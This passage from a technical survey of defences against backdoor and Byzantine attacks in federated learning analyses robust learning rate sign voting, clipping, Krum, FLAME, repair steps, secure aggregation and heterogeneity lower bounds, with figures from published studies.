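In the three-client example used for norm bounding, the best values of w for the clients' data were 1, 1 and -2, with a mean of 0. Suppose the server uses θ = 2 and a learning rate of 0.1, and no client is malicious. When w is between -2 and 1, two updates point up and one points down, so the sign sum is 1, which is below θ, and the server reverses the step. FedAvg would move w a tenth of the way towards 0 in each round, whereas RLR moves it away from 0 by the same amount.

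Starting from 0.1, w passes 1 after 25 rounds. Above 1, all three clients' updates lower w, so the server takes a normal step, and w hovers around 1. Starting from -0.1, w drifts down to -2 and stays near there. Tight clipping and Krum both brought this model to the majority's value, but RLR can bring it to either the majority's or the minority's, depending on where training starts. In both cases, RLR moves the model away from the compromise until the clients' updates have the same sign.

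Clients with identical data have much less trouble with this. Their signs mostly agree when the parameter is far from the optimum. Close to the optimum the signs are random, and with ten clients and θ = 4 the server reverses about 66% of the steps. But those steps are small, and the signs mostly agree again once the parameter has drifted far enough away.

A parameter that only a few clients train is in a worse position. Suppose it serves a class of images that k out of ten clients hold. Those k clients all push it upwards, while the others send tiny updates with random signs. At θ = 4, averaging over the possible votes gives the following speeds, as a share of the speed under FedAvg:

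| Clients training the parameter | Chance of reversal | Average speed of learning |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 66% | -31% |
| 2 | 60% | -20% |
| 3 | 49% | +2% |
| 4 | 34% | +31% |
| 5 | 19% | +63% |
| 7 or more | 0% | 100% |

One or two clients cannot teach the model anything this way, and the server actively removes what they contribute. If the other clients' updates to the parameter are exactly zero, their signs count as zero, and even three clients fail every vote. The first row shows the effect RLR is meant to have on a lone attacker. RLR has the same effect on an honest hospital that is the only one to treat a rare disease, because the signs are identical in both cases.

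### Choosing θ

The absolute sign sum lies between 0 and n. At θ = 0 the rule is plain FedAvg, and when θ is above n the server reverses the step for every parameter. Within that range, θ has to be larger than f, the number of attackers in the round. Otherwise f attackers with the same sign could reach the threshold on any parameter where the honest clients split evenly.

There is also an upper limit. If all n − f honest clients agree and every attacker votes against them, the sum is n − 2f. A threshold that lets unanimous honest clients through in this worst case must satisfy

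f < θ ≤ n − 2f

With ten clients, that allows a θ of 2 to 8 for one attacker, 3 to 6 for two, only 4 for three, and no value for four. In practice, attackers who plant a backdoor also train on the main task, so they vote with the honest clients on most parameters. A higher θ can therefore still work.

The chance of reversal rises quickly with θ. For a parameter on which ten clients vote at random, it is 25% at θ = 2, 66% at θ = 4, 89% at θ = 6 and 98% at θ = 8. A server that raises θ to guard against more attackers therefore makes reversal more likely on every contested parameter, whether or not those attackers appear.

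Ozdayi and colleagues' results with more attackers fit this. On Fashion-MNIST, with similar data on every client, the model's accuracy under attack was 92.9% with 10% of clients corrupt, 89.6% with 20%, 86.6% with 30% and 82.5% with 40%. The attackers themselves may account for part of the drop.

### The convergence theorem

Ozdayi and colleagues also proved that training with RLR converges, provided that reversal is rare. Its probability has to be below 0.25.

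A short calculation gives the same figure. Let g be the step the server would take without RLR. Reversing one entry gᵢ changes it by 2gᵢ, which adds 4gᵢ² to the squared error of the step. If the server reverses each entry with probability p, the expected squared error is 4p‖g‖². This is less than ‖g‖² when p < 0.25, and the step then still points in a useful direction on average. The average step is (1 − 2p)g, which points the same way as g for any p below 0.5, so the condition leaves some margin.

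With ten clients and θ = 4, the chance that RLR reverses a parameter's step falls below 0.25 only if each client, independently of the others, has a probability of about 74% or more of voting with the majority. With 33 clients and θ = 7, about 65% is enough. Clients with similar data may well agree this often early in training. But Zhuang and colleagues trained a small network on Fashion-MNIST with identically distributed data and no malicious clients, and found that RLR still reversed the step for a significant number of parameters.

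Heterogeneous data make the condition much harder to meet, especially towards the end of training. At the weights where FedAvg settles, the average update is zero. With identical data, this can happen because each client has almost nothing left to change, but with different data it happens because the updates cancel, with some clients raising each contested parameter and others lowering it. If the two groups are about equal in number, the server reverses the step nearly every time. Each reversed step is small at first, but it moves the model away from the weights where the updates cancel, as in the three-client example.

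The theorem may understate how well RLR works when signs are split but the average update is tiny, because reversing a tiny step does little harm. Reversal can do more harm when a few clients send large updates and the rest send small ones of either sign, because the average is then substantial and the vote still fails.

### Accuracy in the original tests

Ozdayi and colleagues ran their plus-sign tests both with and without RLR. It either eliminated the backdoor or made it much weaker. The accuracy figures are:

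| Data and clipping | Clean accuracy under attack, without RLR | With RLR |
|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST, no clipping | 93.4% | 92.9% |
| EMNIST by writer, no clipping | 98.5% | 95.2% |
| EMNIST by writer, M = 0.25 | 96.7% | 90.0% |

RLR removed a backdoor that had survived every level of clipping and noise in the same study, and it lowered accuracy by only half a point. On EMNIST, accuracy fell by 3.3 points, which more than tripled the share of digits the model misread, from 1.5% to 4.8%. Since the attack barely affected FedAvg's accuracy, RLR must account for most of the difference.

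The accuracy loss doubled to 6.7 points at M = 0.25. Clipping doesn't change signs, so by itself it would not alter a vote, but it does slow training. With short steps, some of them reversed, the model has probably not caught up by the end of 500 rounds.

The server can also train with FedAvg first and switch RLR on late. Honest clients then learn without interference from RLR for most of the run, and the server relies on reversal to remove any backdoor the attackers have planted by then. A rule that only set contested steps to zero could not remove it. The drawback is that the server starts reversing steps late in training, when honest updates are smaller and less consistent in sign.

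Ozdayi and colleagues tried late activation and found it sensitive to the threshold, with different results at θ = 7 and θ = 8. A difference of one can matter because sign sums move in steps of two, unless some updates are exactly zero. With 33 clients, roughly the number in an EMNIST round, the sum is always odd, so a threshold of 7 requires a vote of at least 20 to 13 and a threshold of 8 requires at least 21 to 12. For a parameter with random signs, the higher threshold reduces the chance of a normal step from 30% to 16%. With 34 clients, the sum is always even and the two thresholds are equivalent. The number of attackers also varies between rounds. If 10% of the population is malicious, about 4% of rounds with 33 clients contain seven or more attackers, and about 1.4% contain eight or more.

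### More skew, and the classes that disappear

Two of the designers later varied the skew deliberately. Ozdayi and Kantarcioglu (2021), in *The Impact of Data Distribution on Fairness and Robustness in Federated Learning*, divided Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10 among ten clients using three Dirichlet concentrations. One client was malicious and held 1,000 images with a plus sign, all labelled as sneakers or, for CIFAR-10, as horses. In addition to accuracy and attack success, they measured the gap between the model's accuracy on its best class and on its worst. Each cell gives the result without RLR and then with it, averaged over five runs:

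| Data | α | Clean accuracy under attack | Attack success rate | Gap between best and worst class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | 1 | 89.9% → 89.0% | 64.3% → 0.5% | 29 → 32 points |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.5 | 89.6% → 88.0% | 69.8% → 3.6% | 33 → 33 points |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.25 | 88.5% → 84.1% | 77.3% → 0.4% | 34 → 52 points |
| CIFAR-10 | 1 | 75.7% → 74.1% | 89.7% → 20.2% | 35 → 46 points |
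| CIFAR-10 | 0.5 | 74.6% → 69.4% | 90.4% → 13.3% | 32 → 63 points |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.25 | 71.8% → 57.1% | 91.5% → 29.9% | 57 → 90 points |

On CIFAR-10, the accuracy lost to RLR grew from under 2 points to nearly 15 as the data became more skewed. The protection also became unreliable. At α = 0.25, the attack success rate had a standard deviation of 21 points across the five runs, so in some runs the backdoor must have worked considerably more often than average.

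A gap of 90 points in the last column means that the model can recognise at most about 10% of the images in its worst class, which is no better than guessing among ten classes. At a low α, only a few clients hold many images of any given class, and the calculation for parameters that one or two clients train predicts this kind of loss. Skew alone had a much weaker effect. With neither an attacker nor RLR, the gap at α = 0.25 was 43 points and accuracy was 72.3%.

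On Fashion-MNIST, the backdoor's success rate stayed below 4% at every level of skew, while accuracy fell by 1 to 4 points. If the task is easy and the clients are not too different, RLR can be worth the lost accuracy, at least against a fixed trigger from an attacker who does not adapt to the defence.

### A test in which RLR failed

Yan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *FedBAP*, tested RLR as a competitor to a defence of their own. Their federation had 100 clients, 10% of them malicious, and the server drew ten at random in each of 200 rounds. They used three backdoor attacks. BadNets adds a fixed square to the images. LP, the attack that Zhuang and colleagues designed, changes only the few layers that matter most to the backdoor. A3FL keeps adjusting the trigger to suit the current global model. For CIFAR-10 with unevenly divided data and a standard image network, ResNet-18, the results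 were:

| Attack | Clean accuracy under attack, FedAvg → RLR | Attack success rate, FedAvg → RLR |
|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 85.8% → 79.6% | 97.9% → 70.3% |
| LP | 75.0% → 65.6% | 91.3% → 3.6% |
| A3FL | 86.2% → 78.9% | 100% → 97.6% |

The attack success rates are averages over the last 20 rounds. RLR reduced accuracy by 6 to 9 points and stopped only one of the three attacks, LP. Heterogeneity was not the main reason for the failure, because with identically distributed data BadNets still succeeded 71.6% of the time and A3FL 100%, though the accuracy loss fell to about 5 points. RLR's effectiveness against LP also depended on the network. With VGG-19, another image network, and identically distributed data, LP succeeded 87.8% of the time despite RLR.

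The threshold was probably high enough. Yan and colleagues took their implementation of RLR from Zhuang and colleagues, who had set θ = 4 for rounds of ten clients with one attacker. If Yan and colleagues kept that value, the number of attackers reached the threshold in only about one round in a hundred.

A3FL succeeds against RLR because its attacker optimises the trigger to keep working even when the global model is unlearning it. RLR can push the weights back, but the attacker then looks for a new pattern that suits the current weights. Dao and colleagues concluded that no robust aggregation rule reliably stops triggers of this kind.

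RLR's weak result against BadNets is more surprising, since the attack's fixed square is much like the plus sign whose backdoor RLR removed in the original tests. Those tests used smaller networks and easier images. Ozdayi and Kantarcioglu's results were also weaker on CIFAR-10 than on Fashion-MNIST, though still far better than these. Competitors may not test RLR with its best settings, but an operator would have the same difficulty choosing them.

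On Fashion-MNIST with 30% of clients malicious, the three attacks tested succeeded 80% to 87% of the time under RLR. Accuracy stayed at about 91%, roughly one percentage point below FedAvg. With ten random clients per round, about a third of rounds would contain four or more attackers, which is too many for θ = 4.

### A gentler version of the rule

Yan and colleagues describe RLR as shrinking the learning rate on contested parameters, whereas the original rule reverses its sign. Shrinking is a natural compromise, and a server could do it, for example, by multiplying each step by the absolute sign sum divided by n.

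In the seven-client example, this would turn the step of 1.71 into 0.73, with an error of 0.40 instead of RLR's 2.05. Without the attacker, the server would move by 0.11 instead of 0.33, which is too slow but in the right direction. The three-client model would still settle at the mean, because shrinking a step does not change where the updates cancel.

However, the backdoor would survive. In the plus-sign example, the sign sum was 2 out of 10, so the attacker would gain 0.022 per round instead of 0.11. The backdoor would grow five times more slowly, but it would keep growing because honest clients have no reason to push the parameter back.

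## Combining the defences, and using them on encrypted updates

A server can combine defences to cover more kinds of attack. For example, clipping easily handles a single oversized update, which RLR does not protect against, while RLR can sometimes remove the small, persistent backdoors that clipping misses. However, some defences interfere with each other, and the order in which the server applies them changes the result. Many federations also encrypt the updates so that the server sees only their sum, which makes it harder to use any defence that inspects individual clients.

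### The order of the steps

Clipping and RLR combine easily, because clipping doesn't change the signs of the updates. In the earlier example, nine honest clients sent -1 and an attacker's 50 raised the average to +4.1. Clipping with M = 1 brings the average to -0.8, and RLR lets the model move in the direction of the honest clients' updates.

Clipping updates before selection can cause Multi-Krum to keep a malicious update. With m = 6 and the seven clients, Multi-Krum alone discards the attacker's update of 10 and returns the honest mean of 0.33. If the server first clips to M = 1.2, the attacker's update shrinks to 1.2, which is close to the majority. Multi-Krum then keeps it, discards the honest update of -1.2 and returns 0.73. Selecting first and clipping afterwards avoids this. If the attacker sends 2.9 instead, Multi-Krum keeps the update in either order, and the result is 0.73 both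 times.

Clipping first can still be the better choice when honest updates vary a lot in length. Adaptive robust clipping, which is applied before the robust rule, raised accuracy considerably on unevenly divided data. Shortening the longest honest updates reduces the spread among them, which makes it harder for malicious updates to pass as honest ones.

The server can apply RLR to only the updates that Multi-Krum selects, instead of to all of them. With m = 4, Multi-Krum keeps only the four majority clients, whose signs add up to 4, so at θ = 4 the server moves the model by 1.05. Without selection, it would have reversed the step. But the sum reaches the threshold only because Multi-Krum has removed the two honest clients who disagreed. RLR makes no sense after plain Krum, which keeps a single update, because one sign can't reach a threshold of 2 or more and the server would reverse every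 step.

Noise has to be added after the vote, because adding it before makes the votes nearly random. Suppose ten honest clients all have updates that would raise a parameter, but each first adds noise with a standard deviation ten times the size of its update to that parameter. Each client then votes for the increase with a probability of only 54%. At θ = 4, the server reverses the step 64% of the time, compared with 66% if the votes were purely random.

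Adding noise after Krum or RLR has a drawback too, because the usual amount no longer guarantees the ε calculated for DP-FedAvg. That calculation assumes one client can change the average by at most M/n. After Krum, one client can change which update the server selects, and two clipped updates can be up to 2M apart. To hide that change with the same noise multiplier z, the server would need 2n times as much noise, or 200 times as much with 100 clients. RLR has a similar problem, since one vote can reverse the step on many parameters at once.

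### Why client noise defeats Krum

If the clients don't trust the server, they have to add noise before they send anything. Guerraoui, Gupta and colleagues (2021), in *Differential Privacy and Byzantine Resilience in SGD*, studied what this does to robust rules. In their setting, each client averages the gradients of b examples, each of length at most C, and adds noise with standard deviation

s = 2C√(2 ln(1.25/δ)) / (bε)

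to every entry. Here ε covers one example in one training step. Over d parameters the noise has a typical length of s√d, which adds to the spread ρ of the honest updates. Krum's resilience condition then becomes

η · √(ρ² + d·s²) < ‖g‖

where η is Krum's constant and g is the true gradient. In the best possible case the honest clients agree perfectly and the gradient has its maximum length C. Even then, the batch must satisfy

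b > η√(8d · ln(1.25/δ)) / ε

For the Fashion-MNIST model with 1.2 million parameters, ten clients, f = 1, δ = 10⁻⁶ and ε = 1, the required batch is about 56,000 examples per update, which is nearly the whole dataset for each client in each step. More generally, Guerraoui and colleagues found that Krum needs a batch that grows at least as fast as √(nd).

The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so violating it does not prove that Krum fails. The distances between updates, however, show a real conflict. If all honest clients have the same gradient g, the squared distance between two of their noisy updates is about 2d·s². An attacker who adds no noise is at a squared distance of only d·s² from each of them, plus the square of its own distance from g. Krum therefore ranks the attacker's update above every honest one as long as it is within s√d of g. With client-level noise of standard deviation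 M and 1.2 million parameters, s√d is about 1,100 times M, so the attacker can send any update of permitted length and Krum will still choose it over the honest ones.

Guerraoui and colleagues ran their experiments on a much smaller model, a 69-parameter classifier for phishing websites, with 11 clients of whom five could be malicious. Instead of Krum they used the smallest-diameter rule, which tolerates more spread but which Blanchard and colleagues had rejected as too slow. With batches of 10 examples, the noise did serious harm even without an attack. With 50, training coped with either the noise or the attacks, but the two together clearly made the model worse. With 500, it coped with both at once. Combining the two protections thus required ten times as many examples per step as using either alone.

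They also proved that, for a class of well-behaved loss functions, the training error with noise can grow in proportion to d. They showed this lower bound using a rule that returns one honest update per step. Averaging n honest updates would divide the variance of the noise by n, so much of this error comes from using a single update, as Krum does.

### The trade-off between privacy, robustness and accuracy

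Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2023), in *On the Privacy-Robustness-Utility Trilemma in Distributed Learning*, asked how much accuracy any algorithm must lose if it is both private and robust. They assume that the server follows the protocol but may try to learn about the clients' data. Each client has N examples, and (ε, δ)-differential privacy protects each example over the whole of training. The error is the amount by which the model's loss on the honest data exceeds the lowest possible loss. Ignoring constants and logarithms, they proved that this error is at least

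d/(ε²nN²) + (f/n) · 1/(ε²N²) + (f/n) · G²

The term d/(ε²nN²) is the error added by requiring privacy when there are no attackers. It grows with the number of parameters, and falls with more clients and especially with more examples per client. The term (f/n) · G² is the error added by requiring robustness without privacy, where G measures how far the honest clients' gradients differ from their mean. More examples or weaker privacy won't reduce this term unless the clients also become more alike.

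The middle term is the extra error from requiring both privacy and robustness, and it arises because the noise that protects honest clients can also hide attackers. In the proof, one client with private data joins n − 1 invented clients, f of which hold only −1 and the rest only +1. Any group of n − f clients might be the honest ones, so the output has to be close to the mean of every such group. An observer could then estimate the private client's average from the output, and privacy limits how accurate that estimate can be.

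This extra error can be small. With 1.2 million parameters and ten attackers, the error from privacy alone is d/f = 120,000 times as large. Common robust rules do much worse. For the median of each parameter and the geometric median, the known error limits multiply the middle term by d, which makes it f times the error from privacy alone. The severe conflict found in 2021 therefore comes mostly from weaknesses in those rules and in the condition used to analyse them.

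Allouah and colleagues reached the lower limit, up to a logarithmic factor and for well-behaved loss functions, with a rule that considers every group of n − f updates. The rule finds the direction in which each group's updates vary most, then averages the group for which this largest variation is smallest. Noise spread over d directions adds little to the variation in any one of them, so the factor d disappears. But like the smallest-diameter rule, this rule has too many groups to check when there are many clients. The computation for each check also grows with d³, so no practical system can run the rule on a large network.

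The trade-off also depends on who sees the updates. Allouah and colleagues cite earlier results showing that privacy and robustness reinforce each other when the clients trust the server to add the noise.

### FLAME: clustering, clipping and noise

Nguyen, Rieger and colleagues (2021), in *FLAME*, combined selection, clipping and noise against backdoors. Selection and clipping come first so that less noise is needed. In each round the server does the following:

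1. It compares the directions of all clients' contributions and looks for a dense group containing more than half of the clients. It discards everyone else.
2. It sets M to the median length of all n updates, including the discarded ones, and clips the remaining updates to M.
3. It averages them with equal weights.
4. It adds noise with standard deviation λM to each parameter, where λ was 0.001 for images and text and 0.01 for network traffic.

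Comparing directions avoids the conflict between clipping and selection, because clipping an update does not change its direction. But it does not detect oversized updates. In the seven-client example, the attacker's update of 10 has the same direction as the majority, so the server keeps it and discards the two honest minority clients. Clipping to the median length of 1.1 then gives an average of 1.04 before noise, compared with an honest mean of 0.33. The example is extreme because a single parameter allows only two directions, but Krum favours the majority in the same way.

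The main test used a backdoor attack that keeps malicious models close to honest ones. Each cell gives the attack success rate and then the clean accuracy under attack:

| Defence | Reddit word prediction | CIFAR-10 | Network intrusion detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| FedAvg | 100%, 22.6% | 81.9%, 89.8% | 100%, 100% |
| Krum | 100%, 9.6% | 100%, 56.7% | 100%, 84.0% |
| Median of each parameter | 0%, 22.0% | 0%, 50.1% | 0%, 87.7% |
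| Clipping and noise | 14.0%, 18.9% | 0%, 78.9% | 14.8%, 82.3% |
| FLAME | 0%, 22.3% | 0%, 91.9% | 0%, 99.8% |

Without an attack, FedAvg reached 22.7%, 92.2% and 100%, so FLAME lost at most 0.4 points by comparison. It lost more accuracy against other attacks on CIFAR-10. It cut the success rate of an edge-case backdoor from 42.8% to 4.0%, but accuracy also fell from 84.3% to 79.3%.

Combining the steps helped most clearly on the network data, with 40 attackers among 100 clients. With noise alone, the server needed a standard deviation of 0.10 to remove the backdoor completely, and accuracy dropped to 54.2%. Clustering first reduced the noise needed to 0.01, but accuracy was still only 80.5%. Adding clipping returned accuracy to 100%. The results also depend on how each step is done. When Nguyen and colleagues combined a simpler clustering method with a fixed clipping threshold and fixed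 noise on CIFAR-10, the backdoor succeeded 51.9% of the time and accuracy was 60.2%, compared with 0% and 89.9% for FLAME in the same test.

In tests without attackers on traffic from six types of device, FLAME needed an average of 1.67 extra rounds, and at most four, to reach 99% of the accuracy achieved without a defence. These figures measure the delay in training but don't show whether some clients lost accuracy.

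According to FLAME's theorem, a model with enough noise for differential privacy has no backdoor. However, the experiments used values of ε from 395 to 4,191. Even at 395, an attacker could multiply the probability of an outcome by up to e³⁹⁵, so the theorem provides no meaningful guarantee. The evidence for FLAME is therefore its test results, which depend on the attacks chosen.

### Hammer and Anvil: adding a repair step

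In *Hammer and Anvil*, Fenaux, Wang and colleagues (2025) broke FLAME with two malicious clients out of 20. Their attacker knows the full defence and sees every honest update before sending its own. Against Krum, all malicious clients send the same update to lower their scores. The attacker then searches along the line from the average honest update to the backdoor update for the furthest point that Krum still selects.

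Fenaux and colleagues explain such failures by how far malicious updates are from honest ones. Filters and clipping, the "anvil", work well against distant updates but let close ones through. The "hammer" is a repair step that trains the combined model further on clean data. It removes weakly planted backdoors but can't remove strong ones without damaging the model. The filter forces the attacker to keep malicious updates close to honest ones, and the repair step then removes the weak backdoors that those updates can still plant. FLAME has no repair step.

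For the repair, the server needs its own clean data. In the main test it had 2,000 CIFAR-10 images, slightly fewer than one client held. The repair training uses a changing learning rate and clips the gradients to keep it stable. The table shows how many of the 20 clients had to be attackers for the backdoor to succeed more than half the time, with at most eight tested. Multi-Metrics is a filter that combines three distance measures, and median of means takes the median of small-group averages. The last two columns give results after repair, with either eight attackers or the number that broke the combination.

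| Defence | Attackers needed without repair | With repair | Attack success rate | Clean accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Krum | 1 | more than 8 | 26.9% | 76.0% |
| FLAME | 2 | more than 8 | 13.7% | 74.9% |
| Multi-Metrics | 4 | more than 8 | 35.5% | 79.6% |
| Norm bounding | 1 | 4 | 67.9% | 83.5% |
| Median of means | 2 | 2 | 84.7% | 79.1% |

The three filters also limited the backdoor when the clients' data differed, at a Dirichlet concentration of 0.5, with backdoor success rates of 12.6% to 37.9% and accuracy of 70.1% to 74.3%. Fenaux and colleagues call these combinations undefeated, but a backdoor that works a third of the time could still be very useful to an attacker. With eight attackers and no defence, accuracy was 84.6%, so the three successful combinations were 5 to 10 points less accurate. The paper does not report the loss of accuracy without an attack.

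The argument also assumes that the best attack on the filter is the best attack on the combination. This holds if only distance determines whether a backdoor survives the repair, but an attacker might design a backdoor at the same distance that is harder to unlearn. The clean data must also resemble the clients' data. If it contains no cases of a rare disease, the repair may weaken what the model learned from the only hospital treating that disease.

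### What the server must see

All these combinations assume that the server can read each client's update, but an update can reveal private training data. Secure aggregation hides the updates by adding random masks that cancel in the sum. Suppose two clients with updates 0.9 and 1.0 agree on the random number 412. The first adds it and sends 412.9, and the second subtracts it and sends -411.0. The server learns only that the sum is 1.9. Real protocols do this for every parameter, using arithmetic that wraps around at a large number, and can still recover the sum if some clients drop out.

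| Defence | What the server needs | How it can get this from hidden updates |
|---|---|---|
| Clipping | Assurance that no update is longer than M | Clients clip their own updates and prove the length |
| Noise after aggregation | The sum | Secure aggregation already provides it |
| Krum | The distance between every pair of updates | Clients compute the distances on encrypted pieces |
| RLR | The count of positive and negative signs for each parameter | A second hidden sum, of the signs |

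Central noise is the easiest to add. The clients can supply it themselves, so that the server never sees the exact sum. If each of n clients adds noise with standard deviation zM/√n, the noise in the sum has standard deviation zM, the same as in DP-FedAvg. With 100 clients and z = 1, each client adds noise of only 0.1M, a tenth of the noise it would need if the server could see its update. If 10% of the clients maliciously leave out their share, the standard deviation of the total noise falls by about 5%.

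RLR needs only the sum of the signs, so clients can also submit their votes through secure aggregation. But a malicious client could outvote the others by sending 100 instead of 1. Each client would therefore have to prove, for every parameter, that its vote is valid and matches the sign of its update.

### Proving that an update is short

Clipping needs a similar proof, because a malicious client won't clip its own update voluntarily. *RoFL* (Lycklama, Burkhalter and colleagues, 2021) builds such proofs into secure aggregation. Each client sends a commitment to every entry of its update. A commitment is a sealed value that the client can't change later and that the server can add to other commitments without opening it. A range proof then shows that the sealed number lies within certain limits, without revealing it.

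To prove that an update's norm is at most M, the client also commits to the square of each entry and proves that the squares add up to less than M². But the arithmetic wraps around, so a large entry can have a small square. If it wrapped at 100, for example, the square of 10 would be 0. The client therefore also proves that every entry is small.

The server still has to choose M. Lycklama and colleagues let clients report the lengths of their updates and set M to 1.5 times the median, which fewer than half of the clients cannot push above the honest range by lying. They measured the cost with 48 clients, for models that are small by current standards. Each cell gives the time per round and the final accuracy:

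| Task and parameters | Secure aggregation alone | With length proofs | With proofs and compression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, 19,000 | 2 s, 99% | 131 s, 99% | 26 s, 97% |
| CIFAR-10, 62,000 | 2 s, 61% | 280 s, 60% | 53 s, 58% |
| CIFAR-10, 273,000 | 21 s, 86% | 2,250 s (estimated), 85% | 208 s, 82% |

The proofs multiplied each client's data traffic by 36 or 37. Compression, which trains the model through a smaller set of parameters, reduced this factor to between 5 and 10 but lowered accuracy by 2 to 4 points compared with secure aggregation alone. With a loose threshold, the clipping that the proofs enforce often lowers accuracy by less than this.

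Limiting each entry separately takes less work, because the server can check a random sample of entries after the clients have committed to them. On a text model with 818,000 parameters, this took only 1.3 times as long as plain secure aggregation, but needed 25 times the traffic. Checking a random sample does not work for limiting the total length, because a single huge entry could make the sum of squares wrap around.

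The server's work also grows with the number of clients. At 262,000 parameters, checking one client's proof took about 20 seconds. At that rate, one machine would need about 36 hours to check a round with 6,500 phones, as in Google's Spanish keyboard training. The server can, however, divide the work among many machines and start the next round before the checks are finished.

### Krum and FLAME on hidden updates

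Krum needs the distances between clients' updates, which the server can't compute from their sum alone. In *Byzantine-Resilient Secure Federated Learning* (2020), clients split their updates into encrypted shares, exchange them and compute distances on the shares. The server recovers only the distances, uses them to select clients and then obtains the sum of the selected updates. The method was about as accurate as FedAvg in a test with 40 clients, up to 12 of them malicious, but its computation and communication grow with the square of the number of clients. *ByzSecAgg* (2023) applies Multi-Krum in a similar way.

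*Private Aggregation for Byzantine-Resilient Heterogeneous Federated Learning* (2025) points out that both methods reveal the distances between updates to the server. From all these distances, the server can work out how the updates lie relative to one another, and so which hospitals have similar patients.

*Efficient Byzantine-Robust Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning via Dimension Compression* (2025) compresses updates into shorter vectors only for the step used to detect attackers, and aggregates them at full size. This reduced computation by a factor of 25 to 35 and communication by a factor of 17, compared with the same method without compression.

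Nguyen and colleagues built an encrypted version of FLAME that splits each update between two servers, neither of which can read it alone. For the Reddit model, with about 20 million parameters and 100 clients, one round took the servers about six hours. The clients also have to trust the two servers not to combine their shares. Lycklama and colleagues report, from discussions with companies, that organisations have struggled to set this up, even with an outside non-profit running the second server.

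## Why differences between honest clients limit every defence

A server needs a rule for handling a client whose update differs from the rest, whether or not the updates are encrypted. In the seven-client example, Krum excluded the two honest minority clients along with the attacker. Better rules lose less accuracy this way, but a mathematical lower bound shows that no rule can avoid the loss entirely if the honest clients' data differ.

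### A measure of heterogeneity and a lower bound

The theory assumes that clients send gradients instead of the results of several training passes. Let gᵢ be the gradient that honest client i computes from all its data, and let ḡ be the mean of these gradients over the n − f honest clients. The heterogeneity G² is a limit on their average squared distance from the mean:

(1/(n − f)) · Σ ‖gᵢ − ḡ‖² ≤ G²

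This must hold for every setting of the model's weights. The six honest updates in the running example have an average squared distance of 1.04 when treated as gradients. If all clients had the same data, G² would be zero.

The mean gradient ḡ is zero at the weights that suit the honest clients best on average, so its length shows how far from those weights training has ended. Karimireddy and colleagues proved that no algorithm can guarantee a squared length below the order of (f/n) · G². Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Distributed Learning*, gave a version with an explicit constant. For any algorithm, there are cases in which the final weights satisfy

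‖ḡ‖² ≥ ¼ · f/(n − 2f) · G²

The bound grows with the share of attackers and with the differences between honest clients, and it is zero if either is zero. It does not depend on how long training lasts or how many gradients the clients compute.

### Two specialists or two attackers

Suppose ten hospitals train a model with one parameter, w, and each sends the distance from w to the best value for its own data. Eight hospitals behave as if their best value is 0, and two as if theirs is 1. The server's operator knows that up to two of the ten may be malicious.

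If the two hospitals at 1 are attackers with invented data, the right answer is 0, the mean of the eight honest hospitals. But the two may instead be honest specialists in a rare disease, and two of the hospitals at 0 may be attackers imitating their neighbours. In that case six honest hospitals are at 0 and two are at 1, so the right answer is their mean, 0.25.

The server receives identical messages in both cases in every round, so any w it chooses differs from the right answer by at least 0.125 in one of them. The squared error in that case is at least 0.0156, which equals the value of the formula for n = 10, f = 2 and G² = 0.1875, the heterogeneity in the second case.

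Whatever value the server returns will be wrong in at least one of the two cases. Krum returns 0, which is exactly right if the two clients are attackers but off by 0.25 if they are specialists. FedAvg returns 0.2, which is nearly right if they are specialists but lets them move the model by 0.2 if they are attackers.

### What the bound assumes

The argument holds only if the server cannot verify the clients' data, attackers can imitate an honest client, and honest clients' updates still differ at the best shared weights. The bound covers only how well the model fits honest data, so it does not limit how well a defence can stop a backdoor on inputs that no honest client holds.

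A single limit G² often does not exist, even for simple models. Suppose one client's gradient is w and another's is always 0. Their average squared distance from the mean is w²/4, which grows without bound as w grows. Allouah and colleagues therefore let the limit grow with the mean gradient ḡ, replacing G² with G² + B²‖ḡ‖². In this example B = 1 is enough. The denominator in the lower bound then becomes n − (2 + B²)f, and no algorithm can give any guarantee once the attackers' share reaches the breakdown point, 1/(2 + B²). The breakdown point is one half for B² = 0, a third for B² = 1 and a quarter for B² = 2.

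Allouah and colleagues tested four robust rules, including Krum, on handwritten digits, with ten honest clients that each held images of only one digit. All four rules failed once there were four attackers, which made up more than a quarter of all clients. The old limit of one half could not explain why the rules failed with so few attackers.

Karimireddy and colleagues suggest that large neural networks can avoid this bound. If a model has enough parameters to fit every client's data at once, all honest gradients shrink to zero, and any attack stands out late in training. They proved that such models converge to the optimum if B² is small enough for the share of attackers. In the hospital example, a larger model could learn to recognise the rare disease and handle those patients' data differently. This works only if the clients' examples do not contradict one another and training continues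 until the model fits them, including the rare cases.

### Whether clipping or trusted data gets round it

The lower bound applies to every algorithm, so a server cannot avoid it by choosing a better fixed clipping threshold. Allouah and colleagues proved that adaptive robust clipping (ARC) can bring the error below the bound if honest gradients are not too long at the start of training. Near the breakdown point, the worst cases behind the bound involve clients whose best weights are extremely far apart. ARC never returns a vector longer than the longest honest gradient, so attackers cannot drive the model that far away.

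The constants in the theorem make this a narrow exception. With B² = 2, the breakdown point is 25%, and below it the theorem guarantees an improvement only when the share of attackers is within about 0.02 percentage points of 25%. Only a federation with more than 1,440 clients can have a share in that range. A fuller version of the theorem raises the breakdown point to 50%, but when there are few attackers, the server still cannot tell two specialists from two attackers.

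Trusted data can help more, because the server can check whether an unusual update improves predictions on examples it knows to be correct, but those examples must include the unusual cases. *BOBA* (Bao and He, 2022) studies a server that holds a few samples of every class. If clients differ only in their mix of classes, each honest gradient is close to a weighted average of the class gradients. The server can estimate every client's mix and drop any client whose estimated mix includes, for instance, a strongly negative share of one class.

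An attacker then has to send something that a real mix of classes could produce, but it can still lie about its mix. Bao and He conclude that an error of the order of f/n is unavoidable. Their guarantee also requires each class to outweigh the attackers, so if only one hospital treats a disease, a single attacker voids the guarantee.

Relying on trusted data can also lower accuracy. The defence FLTrust compares each client's update with one the server computes from its own small dataset. In tests with no attackers and with digits divided unevenly among clients, *Fed-Credit* (2024) measured 72.3% accuracy for FLTrust and about 96% for FedAvg. FLTrust also learned more slowly, so longer training might have narrowed the gap.

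### The robustness coefficient

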